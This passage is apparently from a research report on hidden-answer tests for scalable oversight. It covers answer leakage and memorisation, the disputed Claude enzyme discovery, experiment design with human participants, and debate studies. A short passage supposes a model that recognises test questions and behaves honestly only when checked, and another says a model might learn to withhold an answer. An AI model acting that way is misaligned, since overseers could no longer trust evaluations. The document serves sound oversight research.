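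The same check works for science questions. Researchers remove everything someone would need to derive the answer and leave just enough to identify the experiment. For a reaction yield, they might name the laboratory and the product but not the temperature or the catalyst. If the model gives the yield to the decimal place, the result was almost certainly in its training data. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the result was absent, because another prompt might elicit the number. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat the memorization they find as a lower bound. They found traces of inflation and unemployment figures even in the model's internal representations of sentences that omitted them.

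The best way to keep answers from a model is to use results that nobody had written down in public before its training cutoff. Epoch AI publishes a dated check of this kind for *FrontierMath Erdős*, its set of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. As of 29 October, the latest published cutoff of any model it had tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems. A hidden-answer test can't use open problems, since somebody has to know the answer, but its organisers can make the same check. For each question, they would record the earliest date on which the result appeared in a talk, thesis, preprint or code repository and compare that date with the model's cutoff, since the journal publication date is often too late to be useful.

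### Published relatives of the answer

An answer can be new even when most of the work behind it has already been published. One problem in First Proof's second batch, about a shape related to the paper Möbius band, closely resembled a problem its author had already solved and published. Three AI systems solved it, and Abouzaid and colleagues found that all three had adapted the earlier proof to the new problem. Several solutions followed the earlier article's phrasing, sometimes line by line. They used its own terms, such as "bends", and even its letters for the same objects, but never cited it.

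Vocabulary borrowed from a particular paper is a good sign that a model remembers the paper, but it doesn't prove that the model already had the answer. Following the mathematician Terence Tao, *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution it has read. Closer to the other end, it recombines known results in ways that can count as real research. Experts may find it hard to say where a given solution falls.

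The value of a test problem depends on how much work remains for someone who has the earlier paper. Changing the parameters of a published calculation helps only if the solver has to redo the calculation. New values for the three charges in the black-hole entropy 2π√(N₁N₅n) would not hide the answer, because a model that has memorized the formula can plug them in. By contrast, moving the black-string problem from five dimensions to four changed the equations.

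Changing a parameter also makes memorisation easier to detect, because researchers can count how many wrong answers match the original published one. If many match, the model is repeating what it has read, but if the wrong answers are scattered, it is probably miscalculating.

A literature search before the test can find related results that the question's author missed, as an AI search did for one of the problems that First Proof dropped. The organisers can't assume that an AI system will run such a search unprompted. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that only 38% came with any report of how their makers had checked that results were new. The figure is rough, because the survey's coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about whether a system's code was public.

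### Answers discussed with a model

Scientists now use AI models to write code, check derivations and polish drafts. If a provider keeps those conversations and trains on them, an unpublished answer they contain can end up in the next model. A dispute in September and October 2026 showed how hard it is to tell afterwards whether this has happened.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes a system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours and picked out an enzyme that sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic believed nobody had noticed the rest of the system. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

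Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team had published nothing on them. But it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on a New York Times interview. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models.

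Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre stopped using Claude anyway.

In October, Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implied.

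Some evidence suggests that the agents didn't need a leak. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic technical report, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. They link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. Anyone who looks at the sequence can see the repeats, so it's quite possible that the agents found them independently. But a transcript can't show whether something the model had read made it more inclined to treat the pattern as important.

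Other sources of help are also hard to exclude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. Anthropic said its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, but according to the technical report, they also directed the analysis that followed the first search. The discovery could therefore have come from leaked conversations, published work on related systems, human hints, the agents' own search, or a combination of these.

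Anthropic could learn more by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before the Copenhagen team first discussed the repeats with Claude. If the older model also found the repeats, the conversations were not necessary, but if it failed, that might only be because it was a weaker model.

A dispute like this would spoil a hidden-answer test even if no leak had occurred, because the researchers could not rule one out. It's easier to prevent a leak in advance by using models with zero data retention, as First Proof did. But this meant Abouzaid and colleagues could not try their candidate problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on those terms. It later passed five of the ten problems in the test. Experts who want a model's help without relying on a provider's promise not to keep their data can run a downloaded model on their own computer. People can also leak answers,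 so First Proof asked its contributors not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026.

### Answers found during the test

Agents with web access have sometimes found a benchmark's answers during the test. They may also find the result in a paper that appeared after the researchers finished their literature search. One of the TheoPhysEval solutions appeared in the literature soon after Chandra and colleagues completed their experiments.

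Comparing runs with and without web search gives a rough measure of the problem. The five agents that Chandra and colleagues tested succeeded in 177 of 250 attempts with web search and 174 without it, a difference of about one percentage point. GLM 5.3 lowered the web total because it made an early sign error in its web run that carried through a set of linked problems. The other four agents solved 156 of 200 with web search and 148 without it, a gain of four percentage points.

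As far as the team knew, none of the answers were online, so those four points reflect a good deal of chance and some help from related papers. They are a useful baseline for similar questions. If web access raised scores on another set by 20 points, the researchers should suspect that agents were finding answers as well as background.

Comparing scores with and without web search shows how much the search helped only if nothing else changes, as in TheoPhysEval. For the best CritPt scores from 2025, the setup with tools added code execution as well as web search, so the scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from looking things up.

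Researchers should also record every page an agent opens and search the record for the hidden answer. If the agent opened a page containing the answer, they should repeat the question with that page blocked. Marking the reply wrong would be unfair, since the agent might have solved the problem without that page.

Cutting off the web prevents the leak altogether. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the model works on a computer with no network connection but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Agents may lose little without the web, since adding such a library made no difference to accuracy on another set of open mathematical conjectures.

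Participants need the same restrictions as the model. If they can search freely, they may find the answer themselves or paste a page containing it into the chat.

### Clues in the question

The wording of a question can reveal its answer. Asking why the yield of isoamyl acetate fell when the chemists doubled the catalyst reveals that the yield fell. A neutral version would ask how the yield changed. Listing exactly the quantities that appear in the formula is a less obvious clue, so it helps to add some irrelevant ones, as in TheoPhysEval.

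Researchers can find such clues by deleting the information a solver should need and asking the question again. If a model is right 80% of the time about whether a yield rises or falls, and still right 75% of the time when the question omits the reaction conditions, then most of its success comes from the question's wording or from memory.

Details that look harmless can also lead a model to the source. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their results with investors, with names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from a transcript that consisted mostly of general remarks about orders, shipments and advertising. It identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's. An unusual catalyst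 or a home-made detector could identify a laboratory as easily, so disguising a published experiment is a poor substitute for using an unpublished one.

The staff who run the sessions can also give clues. Someone who knows the answer may help a participant phrase a follow-up question, or may look pleased when the model gets it right. It is safer if nobody in contact with the participants has seen the answer key.

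### Why skill and memory look alike

Once a model may have seen an answer, more questioning cannot show whether it could have found the answer by itself. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make this argument by comparing the real model, whose training data included the outcome, with an imaginary one trained by the same procedure only on data from before the outcome. Researchers want to know what the imaginary model would answer, but they can question only the real one.

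When a model is asked to answer as if it had not seen the outcome, a correct answer may reflect skill that would have produced the same answer without the outcome. Or the model may be right only because it has seen the outcome. The answer alone can't show which explanation is true. A wrong answer doesn't settle the matter either, since a model that has seen the outcome can still answer as if it hadn't.

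This also rules out some simple remedies. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not remove the knowledge. Developers could train it to forget the answer, but unless they can examine what the training removed, they won't know whether the model has forgotten it or learned to withhold it. Friedl and colleagues found a similar difficulty with honesty.

The argument applies to evidence from outputs alone. Some researchers have approximated the imaginary model by training only on text from before a chosen date. Questions written after the cutoff avoid the problem, as do questions with changed parameters, provided nobody has published the new answer. For economic forecasts, Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend testing only on periods after the cutoff.

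### How much a leak adds to a score

A simple model shows when leaks are worth worrying about. Let c be the share of answers that leaked and p the model's accuracy on questions it has not seen. If the model always reproduces a leaked answer, and the leaked questions are otherwise as hard as the rest, its observed accuracy is

c + (1 − c)p.

| True accuracy | Score with 10% leaked | Score with 30% leaked |
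|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 28% | 44% |
| **50%** | 55% | 65% |
| **90%** | 91% | 93% |

If a model has seen a fraction c of the answers and has a true accuracy of p, the leak adds c(1 − p) to its score, so leaks raise the scores of weak models most. GPT-6 Astra scored 92% on TheoPhysEval without the web. If five of the 50 answers had leaked to it, its true accuracy would be (0.92 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or 91%. Correcting for the same leak would lower DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 50% to 44%. Leaks can also reverse a ranking. A model with a true accuracy of 50% that has seen a fifth of the answers will score 60%, ahead of a model that has seen none and scores 55%.

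Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate c. Suppose a model scores 70% on a set of published questions and 55% on versions with changed parameters. If the two sets are equally hard, about a third of the published answers have leaked, since (0.70 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.33.

Researchers need many questions to compare a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that a small sample from after the cutoff is not enough to tell skill from undetected memory, and a simple calculation supports this. If the model's true accuracy is 50% and a fifth of the old answers leaked, it should score 60% on old questions and 50% on new ones. But its score on 20 new questions has a standard error of 11 points, so a 10-point drop could easily be chance. A gap of that size is twice its standard error only with about 200 old questions and 200 new ones.

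### When a leak matters less

Leaked answers that ruin a test of what a model can work out may do little harm to a test of what people can learn from it. A model that has memorised the black-hole entropy formula still knows something the chemist doesn't. The chemist still has to decide whether to believe 2π or 4π, and researchers can score that decision. They could therefore run a sandwiching experiment on questions that leaks have made useless for ranking models.

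But participants must still lack the answer. If the model names a paper from its training data that contains the answer and the participant opens it, they have succeeded by looking the answer up. That is a sensible way to use a model, but it won't help with a question that no paper answers.

Leaks can also make the model too reliable for the experiment to test anybody's judgment. If 80% of the answers have leaked and the model gets half of the others right, it will score 90%.

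A more serious failure occurs when a method picks out memorised answers instead of true ones. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of 100 questions. It tries to work out the other 60 and gets 30 right, for a total of 70. Participants ask each question several times and accept an answer only if it stays the same. All 40 memorised answers pass, as do 20 of the others, 10 right and 10 wrong.

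The participants accepted 60 answers, and 50 of them (83%) are right, compared with 70% for the model overall. There is no such gain on the questions the model had to work out, where only half of the accepted answers are right, no better than choosing at random among the model's answers to those questions. Researchers can detect this problem by reporting results separately for questions the model could have seen and questions it couldn't.

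The defence also fails if the model has seen the answer key. It may then repeat the key's mistakes, and participants who believe them will get credit. A model that recognises the questions could also answer them honestly because its answers will be checked, and behave differently elsewhere. It would then pass the test partly from memory, however little the participants knew.

### A checklist

1. Search the literature for the answer and its close relatives before settling on a question. Include theses, talks and code, and use both a specialist and an AI search tool that keeps no data. Repeat the search just before the test.
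2. Change the parameters of any published calculation enough that the solver has to redo it. Keep the old answer, so that replies matching it can be counted.
3. Require zero data retention for every conversation about the question, including trial runs and the participants' own sessions. Ask contributors which AI tools they have already used on the problem, and set aside questions they have discussed on other terms.
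4. Encrypt the answer key, and store the password where neither the model nor the participants can reach it.
5. Post a dated commitment to the key. A standard way is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anybody alters the file, and publish only that. When the key comes out, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare. The file should include a long random string. Without one, an outsider could recover a single yield, given to one decimal place, by fingerprinting all 1,001 values from 0 to 100.
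6. Run the model with and without web access, leaving its other tools unchanged, and keep a log of the pages it opens.
7. Retire questions after use. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that contamination will become a problem over time even for a set that began with open problems. An experiment that revises its method between rounds needs fresh questions each time, because participants and researchers learn from the old ones. Dividing 200 questions into four rounds leaves 50 for each, which gives a standard error of up to 7 points on a single participant's score, so it's worth deciding on the number of rounds before writing the questions.

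## Running the experiment with people

Once researchers have a sound answer key and have kept it from the model, they can give the questions to participants. The researchers need to find out whether a method of questioning the model helps participants reach the experts' answers, and whether participants would have done just as well by copying the model's answers.

### Five conditions to compare

The comparison needs scores from five conditions, all on the same questions:

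| Condition | Set-up | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant with web search** | A search engine and a library, but no AI | Measures what people can do without the model |
| **Model alone** | The full question, asked many times | Gives the score a participant would get by copying |
| **Participant with ordinary chat** | Free conversation with the model | Shows what people achieve without any special method |
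| **Participant with the method under test** | A fixed procedure such as debate or critique | Shows what the method adds to chat |
| **Expert** | A specialist in the field, without AI | Gives an upper point of comparison |

The web-search condition matters because people can find out a lot by themselves. Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers 48 hard two-option questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. One group read GPT-4's answer to each question, spent about 20 minutes checking it online and scored 74%. Ten other people searched the web without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. If the researchers had compared the first group only with people who had no web access, they might have credited GPT-4 with most of the group's score. The 73% is only a rough average because it comes from ten people, whose individual scores ran from 50% to 90%.

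Experts should have as much time as participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices with and without AI models. Novices with the models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

### A procedure

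1. **Recruit from a neighbouring field.** For string theory questions, the participants might be physicists who study solids. They can follow a derivation and ask sensible questions about it, but they can't supply the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 had relied on novices, mostly laypeople or crowd workers. Scientists may behave differently.
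2. **Screen before the test.** Participants answer some practice questions that will not count, and the researchers exclude anyone who scores above a limit they set in advance. Bowman and colleagues excluded their strongest participants after seeing the scores, which leaves more room for doubt.
3. **Explain the task.** In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), participants had to answer every question in a short quiz correctly before they could begin. A warning beside the AI's output told them that it could be misleading.
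4. **Randomise.** Chance decides which condition each participant joins, which questions they get and in what order. Nobody sees the same question twice.
5. **Ask for two answers.** Participants give an answer and a probability that it is right before they see anything from the model, then do the same at the end. They also say why they changed their mind or didn't.
6. **Pay for accuracy and for honest confidence.** A flat hourly rate covers their time, and a bonus depends on the answers and the stated probabilities.
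7. **Keep out other AI tools.** Participants work on supervised computers or record their screens. Zhang and colleagues had their web-only group use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written summary.
8. **Keep out the answers.** The people who ran Zhang and colleagues' sessions could not see the unpublished answers, and saw no results until they had collected all the data. Participants should not learn the right answers between questions either, since nobody will be there to tell them on a problem that is still open.

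Asking participants to answer a question before they consult the model could change how they use it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this by sending half of its participants straight to the chatbot. On college mathematics with GPT-4o, both groups scored 52%, so answering first seems to do little harm.

#### The bonus

A bonus for right answers alone gives participants no reason to admit doubt. Researchers can fix this by adding a payment of

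$10 × (1 − (r − p)²),

where p is the stated probability and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is really 70% sure and states 70% will receive $9.10 if right and $5.10 if wrong, or $7.90 on average. Claiming to be certain would bring $10 or nothing, an average of $7.00. The payment for right answers has to stay, at $10 or more, because otherwise a participant could write down nonsense, state a probability of 0% and collect the full $10.

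Paying for accuracy may not change the results much. Chang and colleagues ran one pilot with a bonus of 10 cents per right answer and one without, and average accuracy differed by only about 3 percentage points. But a bonus makes cheating more attractive. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks an hourly rate, with no reward for performance, and argued that these participants had little reason to cheat. Researchers who pay for accuracy can't rely on that argument, so they need to supervise more closely.

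### Gap recovered

Suppose participants answer 34% of the questions correctly with web search and 58% with the method under test, while experts answer 81%. The gap recovered is the share of the distance between unaided participants and experts that the method covers:

(58 − 34) ÷ (81 − 34) = 24 ÷ 47 = 0.51.

The model scores 75% when the researchers test it alone, so this result is less successful than it looks. A participant who copied every reply would have recovered (75 − 34) ÷ 47, or 0.87. With the method, participants scored 17 points lower than if they had asked the model once and accepted its reply. They lost those points either because they never got the model to state the right answer or because they saw it and rejected it.

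The ordinary-chat score can also change the conclusion. If participants who simply chatted with the model scored 55%, the method added only 3 points, and most of the 0.51 came from access to the model.

When the model is better than the experts, the gap recovered can exceed 1 and no longer measures how much of the available knowledge participants obtained. Researchers could then have experts use the model too, and take the experts' score with the model as the upper point of comparison.

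### Why accuracy is not enough

A participant who copies a strong model gets a high score without judging anything. In the example above, the model gave 75 right and 25 wrong replies to 100 questions. Three imaginary participants could respond like this:

| | Copier | Doubter | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right replies accepted, out of 75** | 75 | 54 | 70 |
| **Wrong replies accepted, out of 25** | 25 | 15 | 10 |
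| **Right answers found after rejecting a wrong reply** | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Final accuracy** | 75% | 58% | 75% |
| **Gap recovered** | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| **Share of accepted replies that were right** | 75% | 78% | 88% |

The copier and the careful judge have the same accuracy and the same gap recovered. But the careful judge caught 15 of the 25 errors, so that participant's list of accepted replies would be much more useful to someone who had to act on the answers. Researchers therefore have to report both how often people accept right replies and how often they reject wrong ones.

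Researchers who study AI advice often use two related measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers questions on which the person's initial answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. It is the share of these on which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers questions on which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these on which the person kept the right answer.

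These measures suit people who already know a good deal about the subject. In a hidden-answer test, participants are rarely right when the model is wrong. If participants know 34% of the answers, the model knows 75%, and the participants' mistakes are independent of the model's, only 8.5 questions in 100 count towards relative self-reliance. On another 16.5, the participant and the model are both wrong at first. Raees and Papangelis's table of the possible cases shows that both measures leave these questions out, yet these are the ones where a person without the answer has to notice that something is wrong with the model's answer. The simpler rates of acceptance and rejection include them.

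Researchers should use each participant's own transcript to classify the model's replies as right or wrong, because the model may answer differently in a conversation than when the researchers test it alone.

#### Including the model's mistakes

An experiment that measures whether people reject wrong replies needs enough of them. A model that is right 95% of the time makes one mistake in 20 questions, which reveals almost nothing about any one participant. Some experiments solve this by telling the model to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Recchia and colleagues avoided that because they wanted to study people who know the model is usually right, since that knowledge is what is most likely to make them trust it too much.

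A compromise is to include extra questions that the model gets wrong by itself, then report results separately for right and wrong replies. Researchers can use these results to estimate the score at the model's usual accuracy, although people may become more suspicious as they see more errors. For example, if the careful judge in the table used a model that was right 95% of the time and kept the same habits, their accuracy would be about 90%, lower than the 95% they would get by copying every reply. They would lose more by rejecting right replies than they gained by catching wrong ones. Even so, 98% of the replies they accepted would be right, so their judgment would still help anyone who could leave the doubtful questions unanswered.

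### How many people and questions

Suppose researchers want to detect a 10-point difference between ordinary chat and a new method, with separate groups of people using each. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

n = 15.7 × V ÷ 0.1²

people, where V is the variance of one participant's score. Part of this variance comes from differences in ability and part from luck on particular questions. If average accuracy is near 50%, ability varies with a standard deviation of 10 points and each person answers m questions, V is 0.01 + 0.24 ÷ m.

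| Questions per person | People per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 393 | 393 |
| **10** | 54 | 540 |
| **20** | 35 | 700 |
| **50** | 24 | 1,200 |

The assumed spread in ability is close to what the scores of Recchia and colleagues' ten web-only participants imply. Scores varied much less among people who had seen GPT-4's answers, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Chance alone would produce about 6 if every answer were an independent draw. Most of these people were probably giving GPT-4's answers to the same 48 questions, which would make their scores similar.

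The table treats the questions as fixed, so it shows how many people are needed to detect a difference on those questions only. Researchers usually want a method that works on other questions too, and a method may help a lot with some and not at all with others. To detect a 10-point difference, the standard error must be no more than about 3.6 points. If the method's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, a set of 50 questions contributes 3.5 points (25 ÷ √50) to the standard error, and differences between people add to that. With 100 questions, the contribution falls to 2.5 points, and 68 people per group would be enough if each person answered 20 questions.

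At half an hour per question and $100 an hour, each group of 68 would cost $68,000. Published experiments suggest the numbers are realistic. Recchia and colleagues estimated by simulation that 106 people in two groups, answering 48 questions each, would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. The college mathematics part of *ChatBench* had only 38 questions, and the scores of participants using GPT-4o have standard errors of 7 or 8 points, too large to detect a 10-point difference reliably.

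Measuring how often participants reject wrong replies takes still more people. If a participant answers 20 questions and the model gets five of them wrong, only those five count toward the rejection rate. Detecting a 10-point difference in that rate then takes about 92 people per group, even with the questions treated as fixed.

Researchers can save money by having the same people work in more than one condition, so that differences in ability cancel out. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between working with and without AI models. This is riskier when comparing ordinary chat with a new method of questioning, because people who have learned the method may keep using it in ordinary chat. A sensible arrangement is to have everyone answer some questions with web search, then randomly assign each person to ordinary chat or the new method.

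### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment with people in 2022. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, not enough time to read the story, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant parts.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five participants for each set and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. They answered 100 questions while chatting with an Anthropic model of 52 billion parameters, then a different 100 without it. They could not search the web either time. They could press a button to clear the model's memory of the conversation, then ask again to check whether its answers were consistent. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right.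 The results exclude the strongest participant in each group, who in the story group had scored 89% without help.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 57% | 49% |
| **Model, asked directly** | 57% | 59% |
| **Model, with the best automatic prompting** | 66% | 67% |
| **People with the model** | 75% | 77% |
| **Combined vote of people with the model** | 78% | 86% |
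| **Experts, from published estimates** | 90% | 94% |

Assisted participants recovered 55% of the gap on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. Both figures are rough, because the 90% used for the exam questions is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the people who scored 94% on the stories had no time limit. Still, assisted participants beat the model by about 10 points even when it had the best prompting, so they were not just copying it.

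Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that participants may have combined their own knowledge with the model's on the exam questions. It found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the stories, where participants could ask the model for a quotation and search the text to see whether it was real. A chemist with an unpublished string theory result has no such text to search, so the exam questions are probably the better guide to what would happen.

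Participants said they learned to trust the model's facts but doubt its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some found it helpful to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions. Participants also noticed that the model's answers would agree with misunderstandings they had brought to the conversation.

Help from the model made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Their calibration error, a measure of how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy, doubled from 6 to 12 points on the exam questions but fell from 17 to 7 on the stories.

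The participants' combined vote was most overconfident when its confidence was highest. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. This was partly because the voting rule multiplied the participants' probabilities as if each had reached a conclusion independently, when they had all consulted the same model and could all have believed the same mistake.

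### Human studies since 2022

Even in 2025 and 2026, few experiments have given people an ordinary chatbot and expert-level science questions. Recent sandwiching studies have often used other tasks. For example, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied how non-experts specify a website, and used an AI model to play most of the users. The nearest studies differ from a hidden-answer test in the sciences in at least one important way: the questions were too easy, the participants knew too much, or the field was law, medicine or biology.

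Recchia and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2022 chat experiment with people who lacked the knowledge. They had 192 people each answer four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. The model had already answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking with the model, significantly below the model's own 75%.

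Participants did much worse when GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, which explains the shortfall. They ended up right on about 82% of the questions it had answered correctly, but on only 72 of the 192 (38%) it had answered wrongly, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant may not have caught any error. In 40 others, participants had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

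*ChatBench* is much larger, with 650 participants in its main study, and includes mathematics and physics. Its questions come from MMLU, so they reach college level at most. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| | People alone | People with GPT-4o | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High-school mathematics** | 41% | 70–73% | 85% |
| **College mathematics** | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| **Conceptual physics** | 55% | 84% | 97% |

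In all three subjects, the model helped people a great deal, but they still did much worse than the model did. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly when tested alone. In 36% of these conversations, the model gave the right answer but the participant did not use it. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. Participants had often asked a different question from the one they were given, or left out a number the model needed.

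Most of the knowledge was therefore lost before participants had a right answer to judge. Some of this loss came from the design, because Chang and colleagues stopped participants from copying and pasting the question in order to imitate people who have a question in mind rather than on paper. A hidden-answer test should give the model the full question automatically, so that the test measures how well people judge and question the replies rather than how well they retype a problem.

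People can do better with an AI model when they know which of their own answers to doubt. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), 30 medical students answered questions about children's medicine, discussed some of them with GPT-4 Turbo and answered again. Accuracy rose above that of either the student or the model alone. The paper attributes such gains to pairs in which one member tends to be right where the other is unsure. But the students chose which questions to discuss, and they had years of training in the subject. Participants in a hidden-answer test would be unsure of nearly everything, so their doubts would do little to help them spot the model's errors.

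Zhang and colleagues' biology study has the hardest questions of the group, and its 57 participants were novices. After statistical adjustment, access to several leading models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy reported in the abstract is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. When participants with the models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. The models often scored higher alone than the people using them did, and participants who deferred to the models more tended to score better.

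## Comparing ways of questioning the model

People who simply chat with a model often do worse than if they had copied its answers. Researchers have proposed many other ways to question a model, from staging a debate between two copies of it to examining its internal computation. They can score all of these methods with a hidden answer key, because they only have to compare the key with the conclusion each method leads to.

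### One answer key for every method

Some methods strengthen the supervisor, for example by giving people a model that criticises answers. Others train the model so that it learns the right lesson from a weak supervisor. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan argued that these are two approaches to one problem, and proposed withholding the true answers in some field and comparing the accuracy of any methods, alone or combined. In one combination, people choose between two replies after asking the model to criticise both, and developers train only on the choices people felt sure about.

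Methods are hard to compare when each is tested differently. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the usual experiments on debate do not generalise to other methods. It proposes measuring how much a method favours a model that tells the truth over one that deceives. Researchers could also measure this with a hidden answer key. They could assign the model an option to defend, without telling it which option is right, and see how much more often participants believe the model when its option is correct than when it is wrong.

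A fair comparison gives every method the same questions, model and amount of participants' time. Methods that train the model also need separate questions for training. Bowman and colleagues did not train the model in their experiment. This excluded many promising methods, but they considered a success without training almost as convincing as one where training was allowed.

The method that scores highest in such a comparison will probably look better than it is. If five methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Researchers should therefore test the top method again on new questions.

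### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a less knowledgeable judge then picks a winner. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

Short debates about the meaning of stories did not help judges in 2022, but later experiments had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people who had read a story debated in front of judges who had not. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after "consultancy", in which a single adviser defends one answer and takes the judge's questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as debaters. Human judges were right 88%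 of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

In both experiments, the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges, added mathematics, programming and logic, and removed this advantage for some tasks. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from giving the judge missing evidence. A chemist reading a string theory derivation already has the whole argument on the page, so these gains may not carry over.

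Consultancy was also a weak baseline because the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the human judges' errors in the 2023 experiment happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In ordinary use, a model usually defends the answer it would have chosen itself. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its side, debate had no consistent advantage over consultancy overall, though it still helped judges when the model was wrong.

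People showed a similar pattern when Recchia and colleagues had them question GPT-3.5. Half of the participants read arguments for both answers before chatting with the model. They scored 73% at the end, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did better than the others on the questions the model had answered wrongly, which are the ones where judgment matters.

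#### Debate about science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges. It used claims about ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Each judge saw one debate and answered the same question before and after it.

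Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The percentages imply 92 judges, so the final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way and may be no better than guessing. The starting score was also low, partly because the researchers made sure that about half of the judges held a false belief about the topic. If confused judges had changed their answers at random, their accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if the arguments had no effect.

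Of the judges who had seen a debate, the 28% who ended at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussing the debate with other judges afterwards did not improve accuracy.

These questions had two options each and were about facts, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in service. None required a calculation, so the experiment can't show whether debate would help someone find a wrong factor of two in a derivation.

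### Critique

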